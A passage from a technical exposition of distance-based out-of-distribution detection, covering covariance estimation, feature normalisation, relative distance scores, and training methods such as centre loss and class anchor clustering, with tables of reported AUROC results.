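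With a shared covariance matrix, all the ellipsoids have the same shape and orientation. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, found that the covariance matrices of the 1,000 ImageNet classes differed by more than sampling error could explain, so a shared matrix is only an approximation.

Using a separate covariance matrix for each class also means that the nearest centre may not belong to the most likely class. In one dimension, suppose class A has its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and class B has its centre at 20 and a standard deviation of 10. An input at 2.5 is 2.5 standard deviations from A and only 1.75 from B. But if both classes are normally distributed and equally common, the input is about twice as likely to come from A, because B's examples are spread over a wider range.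 Adding the logarithm of the determinant of $\Sigma_k$ to the squared distance corrects for this when choosing the label.

Separate matrices also need far more data. With 768 features, each matrix has about 295,000 independent entries, as many as one of EliDecide's ellipsoids, so 1,000 classes require estimating 295 million. Linderman and colleagues tried to reduce the data needed by pulling each class's estimate towards a common one, and compared several versions of the model. Their score measures how much better some known class fits an input than a broad background distribution does. The table gives the AUROC on sets of unknown images that are similar to the known classes (near) or very different from them (far).

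| Covariance | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared matrix | 89.83 | 92.42 | 79.28 | 92.70 |
| Full matrix per class | 90.63 | 93.50 | 70.66 | 86.31 |
| Variances only, per class | 89.14 | 90.86 | 80.60 | 90.85 |

In this test, full covariance matrices performed best on CIFAR-10, which had ten classes, 5,000 training images per class and 512 features. They were clearly the worst on ImageNet, which had about 1,300 images per class and 768 features. Keeping only the variances and ignoring the correlations recovered most of the lost performance.

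Linderman and colleagues also noticed that a class with above-average variance in one direction usually has above-average variance in the others, so much of the difference between classes is in size. A developer can allow for this without estimating more matrices by combining a shared matrix with a separate radius for each class, since a larger radius enlarges the ellipsoid in every direction. The researchers' tests don't cover this option, because AUROC ranks all inputs by a single score. The benefit may be small, because adding a size factor for each class to the variances-only model changed the ImageNet results by less than half a point.

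### When there are too few examples

The shortage of data that affects EliDecide's ellipsoids also affects $\Sigma$. If there are fewer examples than features, the estimated variance is zero in some directions and $\Sigma$ has no inverse. The usual substitute is the pseudoinverse, which inverts $\Sigma$ in the directions with nonzero variance and ignores the others. An input can then move any distance in an ignored direction without changing its measured distance from the centre, so the acceptance region is unbounded.

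Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured how much a poor covariance estimate worsens the detection of unknown requests. They trained a language model on five examples of each intent in ROSTD, a collection of requests to a digital assistant, for 60 examples in total. When they estimated the covariance matrix from those 60 examples, the AUROC was 85.0. When they used about 30,000 examples with the same network, it was 98.9, and most of the improvement came with the first 400. The low score was therefore due to the poor covariance estimate, since the network's features separated known from unknown requests very well.

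A developer with 60 examples can't use the other 30,000, so Talur and colleagues tried estimates that need less data. One keeps only the variances. Another, called shrinkage, mixes the estimated matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix $I$:

$$\Sigma_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\hat\Sigma + \alpha\,\bar\lambda\, I$$

Here $\bar\lambda$ is the average variance over all directions. With their setting of $\alpha = 0.1$, a direction in which the training examples don't vary at all gets a tenth of the average variance, so the region is bounded again. Raising $\alpha$ to 1 would give ordinary Euclidean distance, apart from a change of scale. The AUROC with five examples per intent was:

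| Data | Training examples | Pseudoinverse | Variances only | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 broad intents | 15 | 71.4 | 94.8 | 94.9 |
| SNIPS, 5 intents | 25 | 76.6 | 90.5 | 90.2 |
| ROSTD, 12 intents | 60 | 85.1 | 93.9 | 94.4 |
| OOS, 150 intents | 750 | 94.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 |

Correcting the matrix mattered much more than the choice of correction. A formula that picks $\alpha$ automatically gave almost the same results as setting it to 0.1. With ten examples per intent on OOS, or 1,500 in all, the correction made no difference. Examples from all classes contribute to a shared matrix, so a classifier with many small classes can still have enough data to estimate it.

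### Distances in many dimensions

A Mahalanobis radius of 3 suits a class in two dimensions but would reject practically everything in a typical feature space. If a class is normally distributed in $m$ dimensions, its squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of $m$ squared standard normal variables, which has a mean of $m$ and a variance of $2m$. In 768 dimensions, the squared distance is therefore about 768 with a standard deviation of 39, and the distance itself is about $\sqrt{768} = 27.7$ with a standard deviation of 0.7.

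| Dimensions | 5% of examples are closer than | 95% are closer than | Share within a radius of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 98.9% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 46.8% |
| 100 | 8.8 | 11.2 | practically none |
| 768 | 26.5 | 28.9 | practically none |

Nearly all the examples lie in a thin shell far from the centre. In 768 dimensions, only about one example in 20,000 lies within 25 units of the centre. The density of examples is highest at the centre, but the region around it has so little volume that hardly any examples fall there.

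A distance threshold accepts every input in the ball, including those near the centre, where the class has no examples. An input exactly at the centre even gets the best possible score. This matters if some unknown inputs produce features that are close to average in every direction. It would hardly matter if unknown feature vectors were spread evenly through the ball, because few would fall near the centre when almost all of the ball's volume is close to its surface.

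Adding up many directions can also hide a large difference in one of them. Suppose an unknown class has the same covariance as a known one, and its centre is 10 standard deviations away in one direction. The two classes hardly overlap along that direction, but the squared distance also includes random variation from the 767 other directions. It averages 868 for the unknown class and 768 for the known one, with standard deviations of 44 and 39. A radius of 28.9, which covers 95% of the known class, accepts about 22% of the unknown class.

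These figures assume normally distributed features. Müller and Hein tested this assumption by comparing the lengths of real feature vectors with those of random vectors drawn from the fitted normal distributions. The simulated lengths hardly varied within a class, as the calculation predicts, but in several networks the real lengths varied much more, both within and between classes.

### Mahalanobis++ and feature length

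This variation in length explains why Mahalanobis distance can reject fewer unknown images on the features of a more accurate network. Müller and Hein compared two image networks on NINCO, a set of images that contain no ImageNet classes, using a distance threshold that keeps 95% of known images. SwinV2-B labels 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly, but the threshold on its features accepted 58.2% of the unknown images. For a vision transformer with 84.5% accuracy, it accepted only 31.3%.

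Differences in length between classes can distort the score. Suppose the feature vectors of one class have a length of about 10 and those of another about 2, and each class's sideways standard deviation is a tenth of its length, or 1 and 0.2. If the classes are equally large, the shared covariance matrix gives both a sideways standard deviation of 0.72. An unknown input 0.8 to the side of the short class's centre is then four of that class's standard deviations away, but its Mahalanobis distance is only 1.1. In the same direction, 42% of the long class's members are more than 0.8 from their centre.

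Müller and Hein found that in SwinV2-B, inputs with longer feature vectors got higher rejection scores, whether they were known or unknown. Detection improved when they artificially lengthened the feature vectors of unknown images and got worse when they shortened them. Plain black or other single-colour images tend to produce weak activations and therefore short vectors, so Mahalanobis distance often accepts them even though they should be easy to reject.

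Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides each feature vector by its length before computing the centres, the covariance matrix and the distances. It requires no retraining. In the example, both classes then have a sideways standard deviation of about 0.1, and the unknown input is 3.7 standard deviations away in that direction.

Normalising roughly halved the mismatch between each class's variances and the shared variances in SwinV2-B, from 0.26 to 0.12 on Müller and Hein's scale. The table gives the percentage of unknown images accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of known images.

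| Features and unknown images | Raw features | Unit length |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B, NINCO | 58.2 | 31.3 |
| SwinV2-B, average of five sets | 41.6 | 26.7 |
| 44 ImageNet networks, average of five sets | 42.5 | 34.9 |
| Eight CIFAR-100 networks, average of six sets | 52.5 | 44.1 |

Normalising helped 41 of the 44 networks and lowered the false acceptance rate by an average of 7.6 points. Without one ImageNet network, whose rate fell from 95.5% to 44.5%, the average improvement would be about 6.6 points. Two of the three exceptions are vision transformers from a training recipe that already produces features of steady length. Their shared covariance matrix already fitted well, and normalising raised their false acceptance rate by almost 3 points.

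Normalising is therefore a good default, but full normalisation isn't always best. Janiak and colleagues divide each vector by a power of its length, $z/\|z\|^\beta$. $\beta = 0$ leaves the vector unchanged, $\beta = 1$ gives it unit length, and values in between reduce the differences in length. The best value varied widely between networks and sets of unknown images, and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates the differences. Averaged over 12 networks, false acceptance was 37.2% with raw features, 36.0% with unit length, and 35.3% with $\beta$ chosen for each network from measurements of known images. On these networks, most of which already did fairly well with raw features, normalising helped much less than in Müller and Hein's larger test.

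Other work also suggests the best measure depends on the network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that scores based on class centres did better when the training examples of each class were tightly clustered. They used eight measurements of this kind, all from known training data, to predict a shortlist of good scores for a new network. The best score on the shortlist came 55 to 80% closer to the best possible result than the strongest single score. However, they identified that best score with hindsight, and a developer without unknown examples would still have to choose one from the shortlist.

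### Subtracting the distance to the whole training set

Another way to deal with irrelevant directions is relative Mahalanobis distance. As Linderman and colleagues define it, a classifier compares two squared distances:

$$d_{\text{rel}} = \min_k\, (x-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu_k) \;-\; (x-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} (x-\mu_0)$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the mean and covariance of the whole training set, ignoring the labels. Variation unrelated to the class contributes about equally to both terms, so it cancels out.

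In Linderman and colleagues' tests, relative Mahalanobis distance raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 58.9 to 80.2 for near unknowns and from 69.3 to 83.0 for far ones. On ImageNet, the gain was about one point for near unknowns and zero for far ones. The method also helps less when features are normalised to unit length. Across Müller and Hein's 44 networks, it accepted 38.9% of unknown images with normalised features, compared with 34.9% for ordinary Mahalanobis distance. With raw features, relative Mahalanobis distance accepted 41.8%.

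The subtraction can also undo the main benefit of a distance threshold. The overall covariance $\Sigma_0$ is the within-class covariance $\Sigma$ plus the covariance of the class centres, and $K$ centres vary in at most $K-1$ directions. With 10 known classes and 512 features, there are at least 503 independent directions in which moving an input changes both terms by the same amount. The acceptance region is unbounded in these directions, so an unknown class that differs from a known class only along them gets the same scores, however far away it is.

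### Dividing by the distance to the other centres

Cao, Luo and Klabjan (2020), in *Open-Set Recognition with Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, proposed a different relative distance, which divides the distance to the nearest centre by the mean distance to the others:

$$U(x) = \frac{d(x, \mu_{c^*})}{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k \ne c^*} d(x, \mu_k)}$$

As before, $c^*$ is the class with the nearest centre. $U$ is 0 at a class centre and 1 at a point equally far from all the centres. The classifier accepts an input if $U$ is at most a threshold $\theta$. Class anchor clustering also uses a score that combines an input's distance to one centre with its distances to the others.

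Cao and colleagues argue that open space is riskiest between the centres, and that a ball-shaped boundary does not account for this. Suppose the balance centre is at (0, 0) and the lost-card centre is at (10, 0). The points (2, 0) and (−2, 0) are both 2 units from the balance centre, but $U$ is $2/8 = 0.25$ for the first and $2/12 = 0.17$ for the second. A threshold of 0.2 therefore rejects the first point, which lies between the centres, and accepts the second, which lies on the far side of the balance centre.

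*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) provides some evidence for using the distances to all the class centres, not just the nearest. Known images were typically close to one centre and far from the rest in Mahalanobis distance, while for unknown images the distances varied less. Adding this variance to the Mahalanobis++ score improved detection on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

Although $U$ is a ratio, its acceptance region is bounded. Sharma and Mourya proved in 2026 that it always lies between two unions of balls. Let $A_j$ be the mean distance from centre $j$ to the other centres. For any threshold between 0 and 1, the classifier accepts everything inside the inner balls and nothing outside the outer ones, with radii

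$$r_{\text{inner}} = A_j \cdot \frac{\theta}{1+\theta} \quad\text{and}\quad r_{\text{outer}} = A_j \cdot \frac{\theta}{1-\theta}$$

The inner radius is the value from the first formula or half the distance to the closest other centre, whichever is smaller. The proof uses the triangle inequality. If an input is at distance $r$ from its nearest centre $j$, its distance to any other centre differs by at most $r$ from that centre's distance to $j$. Its mean distance to the other centres therefore lies between $A_j - r$ and $A_j + r$, so $U$ lies between $r/(A_j + r)$ and $r/(A_j - r)$. Setting each bound on $U$ equal to $\theta$ and solving for $r$ gives the two radii. The limit on the inner radius ensures that no other centre is closer to the input than $j$.

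With a mean rival distance of 10 and a threshold of 0.2, the inner and outer radii are 1.67 and 2.5 if the closest rival is at least 3.33 away. Both radii are exact in the two-class example, where the acceptance region around the balance centre is a disc that extends 1.67 units towards the lost-card centre and 2.5 units away from it. The bounds are looser at high thresholds, and at $\theta = 0.5$ the outer radius is three times the inner one.

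One weakness of the formulas is that the size of a class's region depends on how far away the other centres are, not on how spread out the class is. If the developers of the banking assistant add a third intent with its centre at (100, 0), the mean rival distance of the balance class rises from 10 to 55 and its outer radius from 2.5 to 13.75, even though the balance messages have not changed.

The midpoint between the first two centres, (5, 0), used to have a $U$ of 1. Its distances to the other centres are now 5 and 95, with a mean of 50, so $U$ falls to 0.1 and the classifier accepts it. Cao and colleagues wanted to reject points like this. Dividing by the distance to the second-nearest centre alone would avoid the problem, since the midpoint would still score 1. The problem also disappears if all the centres are equally far apart, which some training methods enforce.

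### When more dimensions reduce false acceptance

Sharma and Mourya also used the geometry of $U$ to prove their bound on false acceptance. The bound applies when all $K$ centres have the same length and add up to zero, and when the classifier scales every unknown feature vector to that length too. An unknown input then lies on a sphere, and the classifier can accept it only if its cosine with some centre is at least

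$$t = \frac{1-\theta^2}{1+\theta^2/(K-1)}$$

With four classes and a threshold of 0.2, $t$ is 0.947, so the input must point within 19 degrees of a centre. In three dimensions, four caps of that size cover about 10% of the sphere. They cover much less in many dimensions, because two random directions are then almost always close to perpendicular. The cosine between them averages zero and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{m}$, or 0.125 in 64 dimensions. The resulting bound is

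$$\text{false acceptance rate} \;\le\; K e^{-(m-1)t^2/2} + K\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the largest amount by which the share of unknown inputs in any cap can differ from the share that random directions would give. Sharma and Mourya checked the first term by drawing 5,000 random directions for each number of dimensions, so that $\delta$ was zero:

| Dimensions | False acceptance observed | Upper bound |
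|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.5% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 66% |
| 8 | none in 5,000 | 17% |
| 16 | none in 5,000 | 0.5% |
| 64 | none in 5,000 | about 2 in a trillion |

The bound is loose in few dimensions but falls quickly as the number of dimensions grows. For eight classes and a threshold of 0.5, it guarantees a false acceptance rate below 1% with 27 or more dimensions, and most networks have hundreds.

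The second term doesn't shrink as dimensions are added. With four classes, a $\delta$ of 0.05 always adds 20 percentage points to the bound. Estimating $\delta$ also requires many examples of unknown inputs. When Sharma and Mourya estimated it from 1,500 truly random directions in 16 dimensions, sampling error alone produced a value of 0.044, which would add 17 points to a bound that is otherwise 0.5%.

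Real unknown inputs are unlikely to point in random directions. Training teaches a network to respond to the features that distinguish the known classes, so an unknown input that shares some of those features will point partly towards a known centre. Müller and Hein's results fit this explanation. Mahalanobis++ accepted 35% of unknown images on average, although their networks' feature spaces mostly have between several hundred and a few thousand dimensions. It is a different score, but random directions in such large spaces would be very unlikely to produce so many false acceptances. If a tenth of the unknown messages to the banking assistant point almost exactly at the lost-card centre, the assistant will accept at least that tenth, however many dimensions its feature space has.

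## Training the network so that classes form clusters

How well a radius threshold works depends on the feature vectors that the network produces. Developers can also train the network so that each known class forms a tight cluster around its centre, which leaves more of feature space free for unknown inputs.

### Why ordinary training can leave classes spread out

Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the softmax probability of the correct class. In the earlier example, logits of 3 and 1 gave "lost card" a probability of 0.88, so the loss is 0.13 if "lost card" is correct. Logits of 103 and 101 give the same loss, although the two logit vectors are 141 units apart. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, which is why Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues conclude in *Class Anchor Clustering* (2020) that cross-entropy can't guarantee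 clusters.

Larger differences also keep lowering the loss, so gradient descent can go on pushing examples outwards after the network classifies them correctly. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *A Discriminative Feature Learning Approach for Deep Face Recognition*, trained a network with only two features on handwritten digits and plotted the result. The ten digits were easy to separate, but examples of the same digit were widely spread.

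A ball fits a spread-out class badly. Suppose the "lost card" vectors lie along the x axis from 2 to 20 and the "balance" vectors lie along the y axis from 2 to 20. The centres are (11, 0) and (0, 11), and each ball needs a radius of 9 to cover its class. An unknown message at (6, 6) is 7.8 units from both centres, so the classifier accepts it, even though every known message is at least 6 units away.

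In long training runs with cross-entropy, the examples of each class often concentrate around their mean, a pattern researchers call neural collapse. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) describes how the strength of neural collapse varies between layers and with the training data.

### Centre loss

Wen and colleagues proposed centre loss, which adds a penalty for the distance between each training example and its class centre:

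$$L = L_{\text{softmax}} + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i \|x_i - c_{y_i}\|^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the feature vector of example $i$, $c_{y_i}$ is the centre of its class, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty can't be used alone, because a network could make it zero by mapping every input to the same point. The softmax loss prevents this by keeping the classes apart.

The centres have to move as the features change. Centre loss updates them at each training step using only that step's small batch of examples, because recomputing them from the whole training set would be too slow. If a batch contains $n$ examples of a class and their mean is a distance $a$ from the current centre, the centre moves towards that mean by $\alpha\, n a/(n+1)$. With three examples, a distance of 4 and $\alpha = 0.5$, it moves 1.5 units. Moving the centre only part of the way limits the effect of mislabelled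 examples.

Wen and colleagues tested whether centre loss helps a network decide if two face photographs, or two videos, show the same person. None of the people appeared in the training data. Centre loss raised accuracy from 97.4% to 99.3% on photographs and from 91.1% to 94.9% on videos. Pulling together the features of each person in the training data evidently produced better features for new people too, although the test did not involve rejecting unknown people.

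### Class anchor clustering

Class anchor clustering (CAC) fixes the centres before training. The centres are points in logit space, which has one dimension per known class. Each class's centre lies on its own coordinate axis, 10 units from the origin. With two classes, the centres are (10, 0) and (0, 10). Any two centres are 14.1 units apart, however many classes there are.

Let $d_j$ be the distance from an example's logit vector to centre $j$, and let $y$ be its true class. The loss is

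$$L = \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{\,d_y - d_j}\Bigr) + \lambda\, d_y$$

The first term makes the correct centre closer than the others. It is the same as cross-entropy with negative distances in place of logits, so it has the same weakness. For an example of the first class, it has the same value at (10, 0) and (20, −10), because both points are 14.1 units closer to the first centre than to the second. The second term, $\lambda d_y$, differs between these points. With $\lambda = 0.1$, as in the experiments, it is 0 at (10, 0) and 1.41 at (20, −10).

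After training, CAC moves each class centre to the mean logit vector of that class's correctly classified training examples, because classes that look alike may have settled slightly away from their original centres.

To decide about a new input, CAC turns the distances into relative scores with softmin, which is softmax applied to negative distances, and computes a rejection score for each class:

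$$\gamma_i = d_i\,\bigl(1 - \text{softmin}(d)_i\bigr), \qquad \text{softmin}(d)_i = \frac{e^{-d_i}}{\sum_k e^{-d_k}}$$

It rejects the input if every score is above a threshold and otherwise picks the class with the lowest score. A low score is meant to require both a small distance and a clear preference for one class. In the two-class example, four inputs get these scores:

| Logit vector | Distance to first centre | Distance to second centre | Lowest score |
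|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 0 | 14.1 | 0 |
| (7, 3) | 4.2 | 9.9 | 0.015 |
| (5, 5) | 7.1 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| (20, −10) | 14.1 | 28.3 | 0.00001 |

The point (20, −10) is far beyond the first centre, but its score is about 1,400 times lower than that of (7, 3), because the softmin factor is so close to zero that the distance hardly affects the score. Miller and colleagues argue that the rule minimises open space risk because more distant inputs are more likely to be rejected. The acceptance region is bounded, since the factor never quite reaches zero, but a threshold just high enough to accept (7, 3) also accepts points about 20,000 units past the first centre. A plain radius of 4.3 would accept (7, 3) and reject (20, −10).

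### Ablations of class anchor clustering

Miller and colleagues tested CAC on small convolutional networks typical of that time, using images 32 or 64 pixels wide. MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) each had six known and four unknown classes. CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 had four known vehicle classes and 10 or 50 unknown animal classes. TinyImageNet had 20 known and 180 unknown classes. They ran each test with five random choices of classes.

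The Class Anchor Clustering (CAC) paper measured how much the distances of known and unknown images to the nearest class centre overlap, using the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 0 for no overlap and 1 for identical distributions. Compared with cross-entropy training, CAC lowered the coefficient from 0.700 to 0.573 on SVHN, from 0.946 to 0.868 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.984 to 0.913 on TinyImageNet. If both sets of distances were normally distributed with equal spread, the TinyImageNet values would correspond to AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.73, which is a clear improvement but still too low for any radius to separate known from unknown images well.

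The next comparison removes one term of the loss at a time, or lets the centres move during training. The values are AUROCs:

| Data | First term only | Second term only | Both, fixed centres | Both, learned centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.957 | 0.979 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| SVHN | 0.833 | 0.888 | 0.942 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.739 | 0.751 | 0.803 | 0.791 |
| CIFAR+10 | 0.844 | 0.804 | 0.863 | 0.856 |
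| CIFAR+50 | 0.837 | 0.816 | 0.872 | 0.865 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.717 | 0.749 | 0.772 | 0.764 |

Using both terms beat the better single term by 0.8 to 5.4 points on every dataset. The exact form of the loss seems to matter less. Centre loss with the same fixed centres also combines a pull towards the centre with a term that separates classes, and it came within 1.7 points of CAC on every dataset.

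The evidence for fixed centres is weaker. With CAC's loss, they were at most 1.2 points better than learned centres, and slightly worse on SVHN. This gap could be chance, since CAC's AUROC on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 3 points across the five choices of classes. The version with learned centres also needed an extra cross-entropy term to train stably, so the two versions differ in more than their centres. Fixing the centres helped centre loss more consistently, with gains of 0.3 to 2.7 points on all six datasets, and roughly halved the number of passes through the training data.

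Miller and colleagues acknowledge that equal distances between centres may be a drawback, because the network can't place similar classes close together. In *Deep Uniformly Distributed Centers on a Hypersphere for Open Set Recognition*, Cevikalp, Yavuz and Saribas (2023) instead learn the centres, keep them on a sphere, and add a penalty that spreads them out. On CIFAR-10, the cat and dog centres ended up closest together, followed by automobile and truck.

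### Learning a sphere for each class

Deep-MCDD extends Support Vector Data Description, which fits one ball to one class, to a network with several classes. In *Multi-Class Data Description for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Lee, Yu and Yu (2020) first describe a version that learns a radius for each class. It penalises training examples that fall outside their own class's ball or inside another class's ball. Because the network, the centres and the radii have very different scales, this version alternates between updating the network and updating the balls.

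Their main version replaces each ball with a normal distribution that has the same spread $\sigma_k$ in every direction. The distance from a feature vector $z$ with $m$ dimensions to class $k$ is

$$D_k(z) = \frac{\|z - \mu_k\|^2}{2\sigma_k^2} + m \log \sigma_k$$

Gradient descent trains the network, the class centres $\mu_k$ and the spreads $\sigma_k$ together. The loss for a training example is its distance to its own class, $D_y$, plus a cross-entropy term computed from its distances to all classes. If every $\sigma_k$ is 1, $D_y$ is the same penalty as in centre loss. The $m \log \sigma_k$ term prevents training from making $D_y$ small by increasing $\sigma_k$.

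Deep-MCDD's rejection score is the smallest $D_k$, so a threshold on it accepts examples that fall within a ball around any class centre. In many dimensions, however, a shared threshold doesn't adapt the radius of each ball well to the spread of its class. For example, with $m = 128$ and a threshold of 80, a normally distributed class with a spread of 1 gets a radius of 12.6, which covers 97% of its examples. A class with a spread of 1.2 gets a radius of 12.8, which covers only 18%, because the $m \log \sigma_k$ term raises $D_k$ for every example in the class. Setting a separate threshold for each class from held-out examples would avoid this.

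Lee and colleagues compared Deep-MCDD with Mahalanobis distance on the features of an ordinary softmax-trained network. They used four datasets of numerical measurements and treated each class in turn as unknown. These are the AUROCs averaged over the unknown classes:

| Data | Mahalanobis, ordinary training | Deep-MCDD |
|---|---|---|
| Gas sensors | 0.877 | 0.980 |
| Shuttle | 0.989 | 0.994 |
| Drive diagnosis | 0.838 | 0.870 |
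| MNIST | 0.729 | 0.887 |

Some large losses don't show up in the averages. On the drive data, Deep-MCDD was worse for 6 of the 11 unknown classes, and for one of them the AUROC fell from 0.847 to 0.628. On images it did better in 16 of 18 comparisons. Both exceptions used CIFAR-10 as the known data and house numbers as the unknowns.

Lee and colleagues also tested two methods that train only the relative distances to the class centres, as the first term of CAC does. These methods classified known inputs well but were much worse at detecting unknown ones, which agrees with the CAC ablation. *MAD-OOD* (2025) used a spherical boundary for each class to detect new kinds of malware.

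### Pushing background images away from the centres

These losses use only inputs from the known classes. Developers with a large collection of unrelated images can use it as background data and train the network to keep those images away from every known centre. Cevikalp and colleagues require a background image to be farther from a class centre than that class's own training images, by at least a set margin.

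Cho and Choo (2022), in *Towards Accurate Open-Set Recognition via Background-Class Regularization*, instead define a boundary around each centre. They assume that each class is normally distributed with a variance of 1 in every direction. For each image, they compute the share $P$ of the class that would lie farther from the centre. With 128 features, $P$ is 0.97 at a distance of 10, 0.5 at 11.3 and 0.01 at 13.

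A background image adds $-\log(1-P)$ to the loss, where $P$ is computed for the nearest centre. This term is 3.4 at a distance of 10 and 0.01 at 13, so the loss pushes background images out of the ball but not much farther. A correctly classified known image adds $-\log P$, which is 0.03 at a distance of 10 and 4.7 at 13, so this term does little to stop known images from spreading out within the ball.

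In a test with six known and four unknown CIFAR-10 classes, Cho and Choo used ImageNet photographs as background data, after removing the test classes. The AUROC was 0.757 without the background and known-image terms, 0.821 with the background term and 0.948 with both. They don't report a result for the known-image term alone, so it isn't clear how much of the gain depends on background data. The shape of the loss matters too. A version whose scores fall off rapidly near the centre reached only 0.634 with the same background images.

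Cevikalp and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.906 on CIFAR-10 and 0.814 on TinyImageNet. The CIFAR-10 result is hard to interpret because the network may have seen examples of the "unknown" classes during training. For background data, they used 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, and they do not mention removing the unknown test classes.

Like pseudo-unknowns, background data help most when they resemble the real unknowns. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with an extra "unknown" class of cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class but often failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

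### Whether tighter clusters are better

All these methods assume that compact classes make unknown inputs easier to reject, but this also depends on where training moves the unknown inputs. If known and unknown inputs both move to a third of their former distance from the class centre, a radius a third as large will accept the same share of each as before. Detection improves only if the known distances shrink by a larger factor than the unknown ones.

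The theory behind MahaVar also covers only known inputs. Kim and Yoon prove that when classes are compact and well separated, a known input's distance varies widely from one class centre to another, but their evidence about unknown inputs comes only from experiments.

Harun and colleagues provide the strongest recent evidence in favour of compactness. Across the layers of one image network, they found a correlation of 0.77 between more compact classes and better detection. They then added layers with fixed weights that encourage neural collapse, and changed the earlier layers to preserve more variety. For detection, they used the energy score, which combines the logits, rather than a distance.

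The table shows their measure of spread within classes relative to the separation between classes (lower means tighter clusters), and the share of unknown images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of known ones. VGG17 is a convolutional network, and ViT-Tiny is a small vision transformer.

| Network | Relative spread | Unknown images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| VGG17, ordinary | 0.766 | 94.9% |
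| VGG17, trainable added layers | 0.498 | 74.0% |
| VGG17, two fixed layers | 0.393 | 65.1% |
| VGG17, one fixed layer | 0.375 | 87.4% |
| VGG17, wider fixed layers | 0.320 | 69.7% |
| ViT-Tiny, ordinary | 2.467 | 90.2% |
| ViT-Tiny, two fixed layers | 2.748 | 83.2% |

The first three rows support the usual belief that tighter clusters improve detection, but the rest don't. With one fixed layer, the clusters were slightly tighter than with two, but the network accepted far more unknown images. On ViT-Tiny, detection improved although the clusters became looser. Something other than compactness must explain a good part of these differences. Even the best network accepted about two thirds of the unknown images.

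Ray (2026) reports the opposite effect in *Don't Collapse Your Features*. Ray trained a network on CIFAR-10 with and without centre loss and tested it on house numbers, 50 CIFAR-100 classes and random noise. Mean AUROC was 0.9366 with centre loss and 0.9483 without it, even though centre loss tripled the ratio of between-class to within-class distances.

That gap comes from a single random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. Over five seeds, the version with centre loss ranged from 0.9209 to 0.9448, with a standard deviation of 0.0085. If the other version varies as much, two single runs would typically differ by about 0.012, the size of the reported gap, even if both versions were equally good on average. The mean is therefore weak evidence that centre loss does harm.

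The result for the CIFAR-100 classes, the only test of the three that uses new kinds of object, is somewhat stronger. Ray's AUROC there was 0.8955 with centre loss, with a standard deviation of only 0.0039 over five seeds, and 0.9079 without it, though the second figure still comes from a single run. A small network, trained on noise and some of the house-number images, computes the rejection score from a Mahalanobis distance, a cosine similarity and the uncertainty of the softmax output, so the score is not a plain distance.

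Ray suggests that centre loss squeezes the space between classes and distorts the covariance matrix. The squeezing is hard to reconcile with the tripled ratio, which means the classes moved further apart relative to their size. The distortion is possible, and it would affect Mahalanobis distance more than a plain radius.

The two studies use different scores, so they don't directly contradict each other. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detection methods on 56 networks and found that the pairing of network and method accounted for a third of the variation in AUROC when the unknowns most similar to the known classes were left out. A developer should therefore compare centre loss and ordinary training using the same score as the finished system, over several seeds.

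### Unknown inputs that land inside a known cluster

Tight clusters don't help if the network gives unknown inputs the same features as known ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and tested it on dogs. The dogs' features largely overlapped with those of the cats, and using Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

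A network trained to tell cats from airplanes and trucks can rely on features that cats share with dogs, such as fur. Nothing in its training requires it to learn how cats and dogs differ. Similarly, a banking assistant trained only on "balance" and "lost card" might learn to rely on the word "card". A question about applying for a new card could then get almost the same feature vector as a report of a lost one, and any radius small enough to reject the question would also reject the report.

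Training for tighter clusters could make this worse by discarding details that don't help separate the known classes. Harun and colleagues found some sign of such a loss. When they trained a small classifier to recognise new classes from VGG17's features, its error was 66% with the most compact layer and 42% with an earlier, less compact one. The most compact layer was still better for detecting unknown images, so rejecting new classes doesn't always require the details that distinguish them from one another.

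Li and colleagues estimated how often features fail in this way in networks trained on ImageNet. They trained a linear classifier on the feature vectors of both known and unknown images, an advantage a real detector doesn't have, and tested it on new images from the same sources. It still couldn't cleanly separate difficult unknowns from known images. They call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses the features. This slightly overstates the result, because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary, and a curved one such as a sphere might separate some of the images it confuses.

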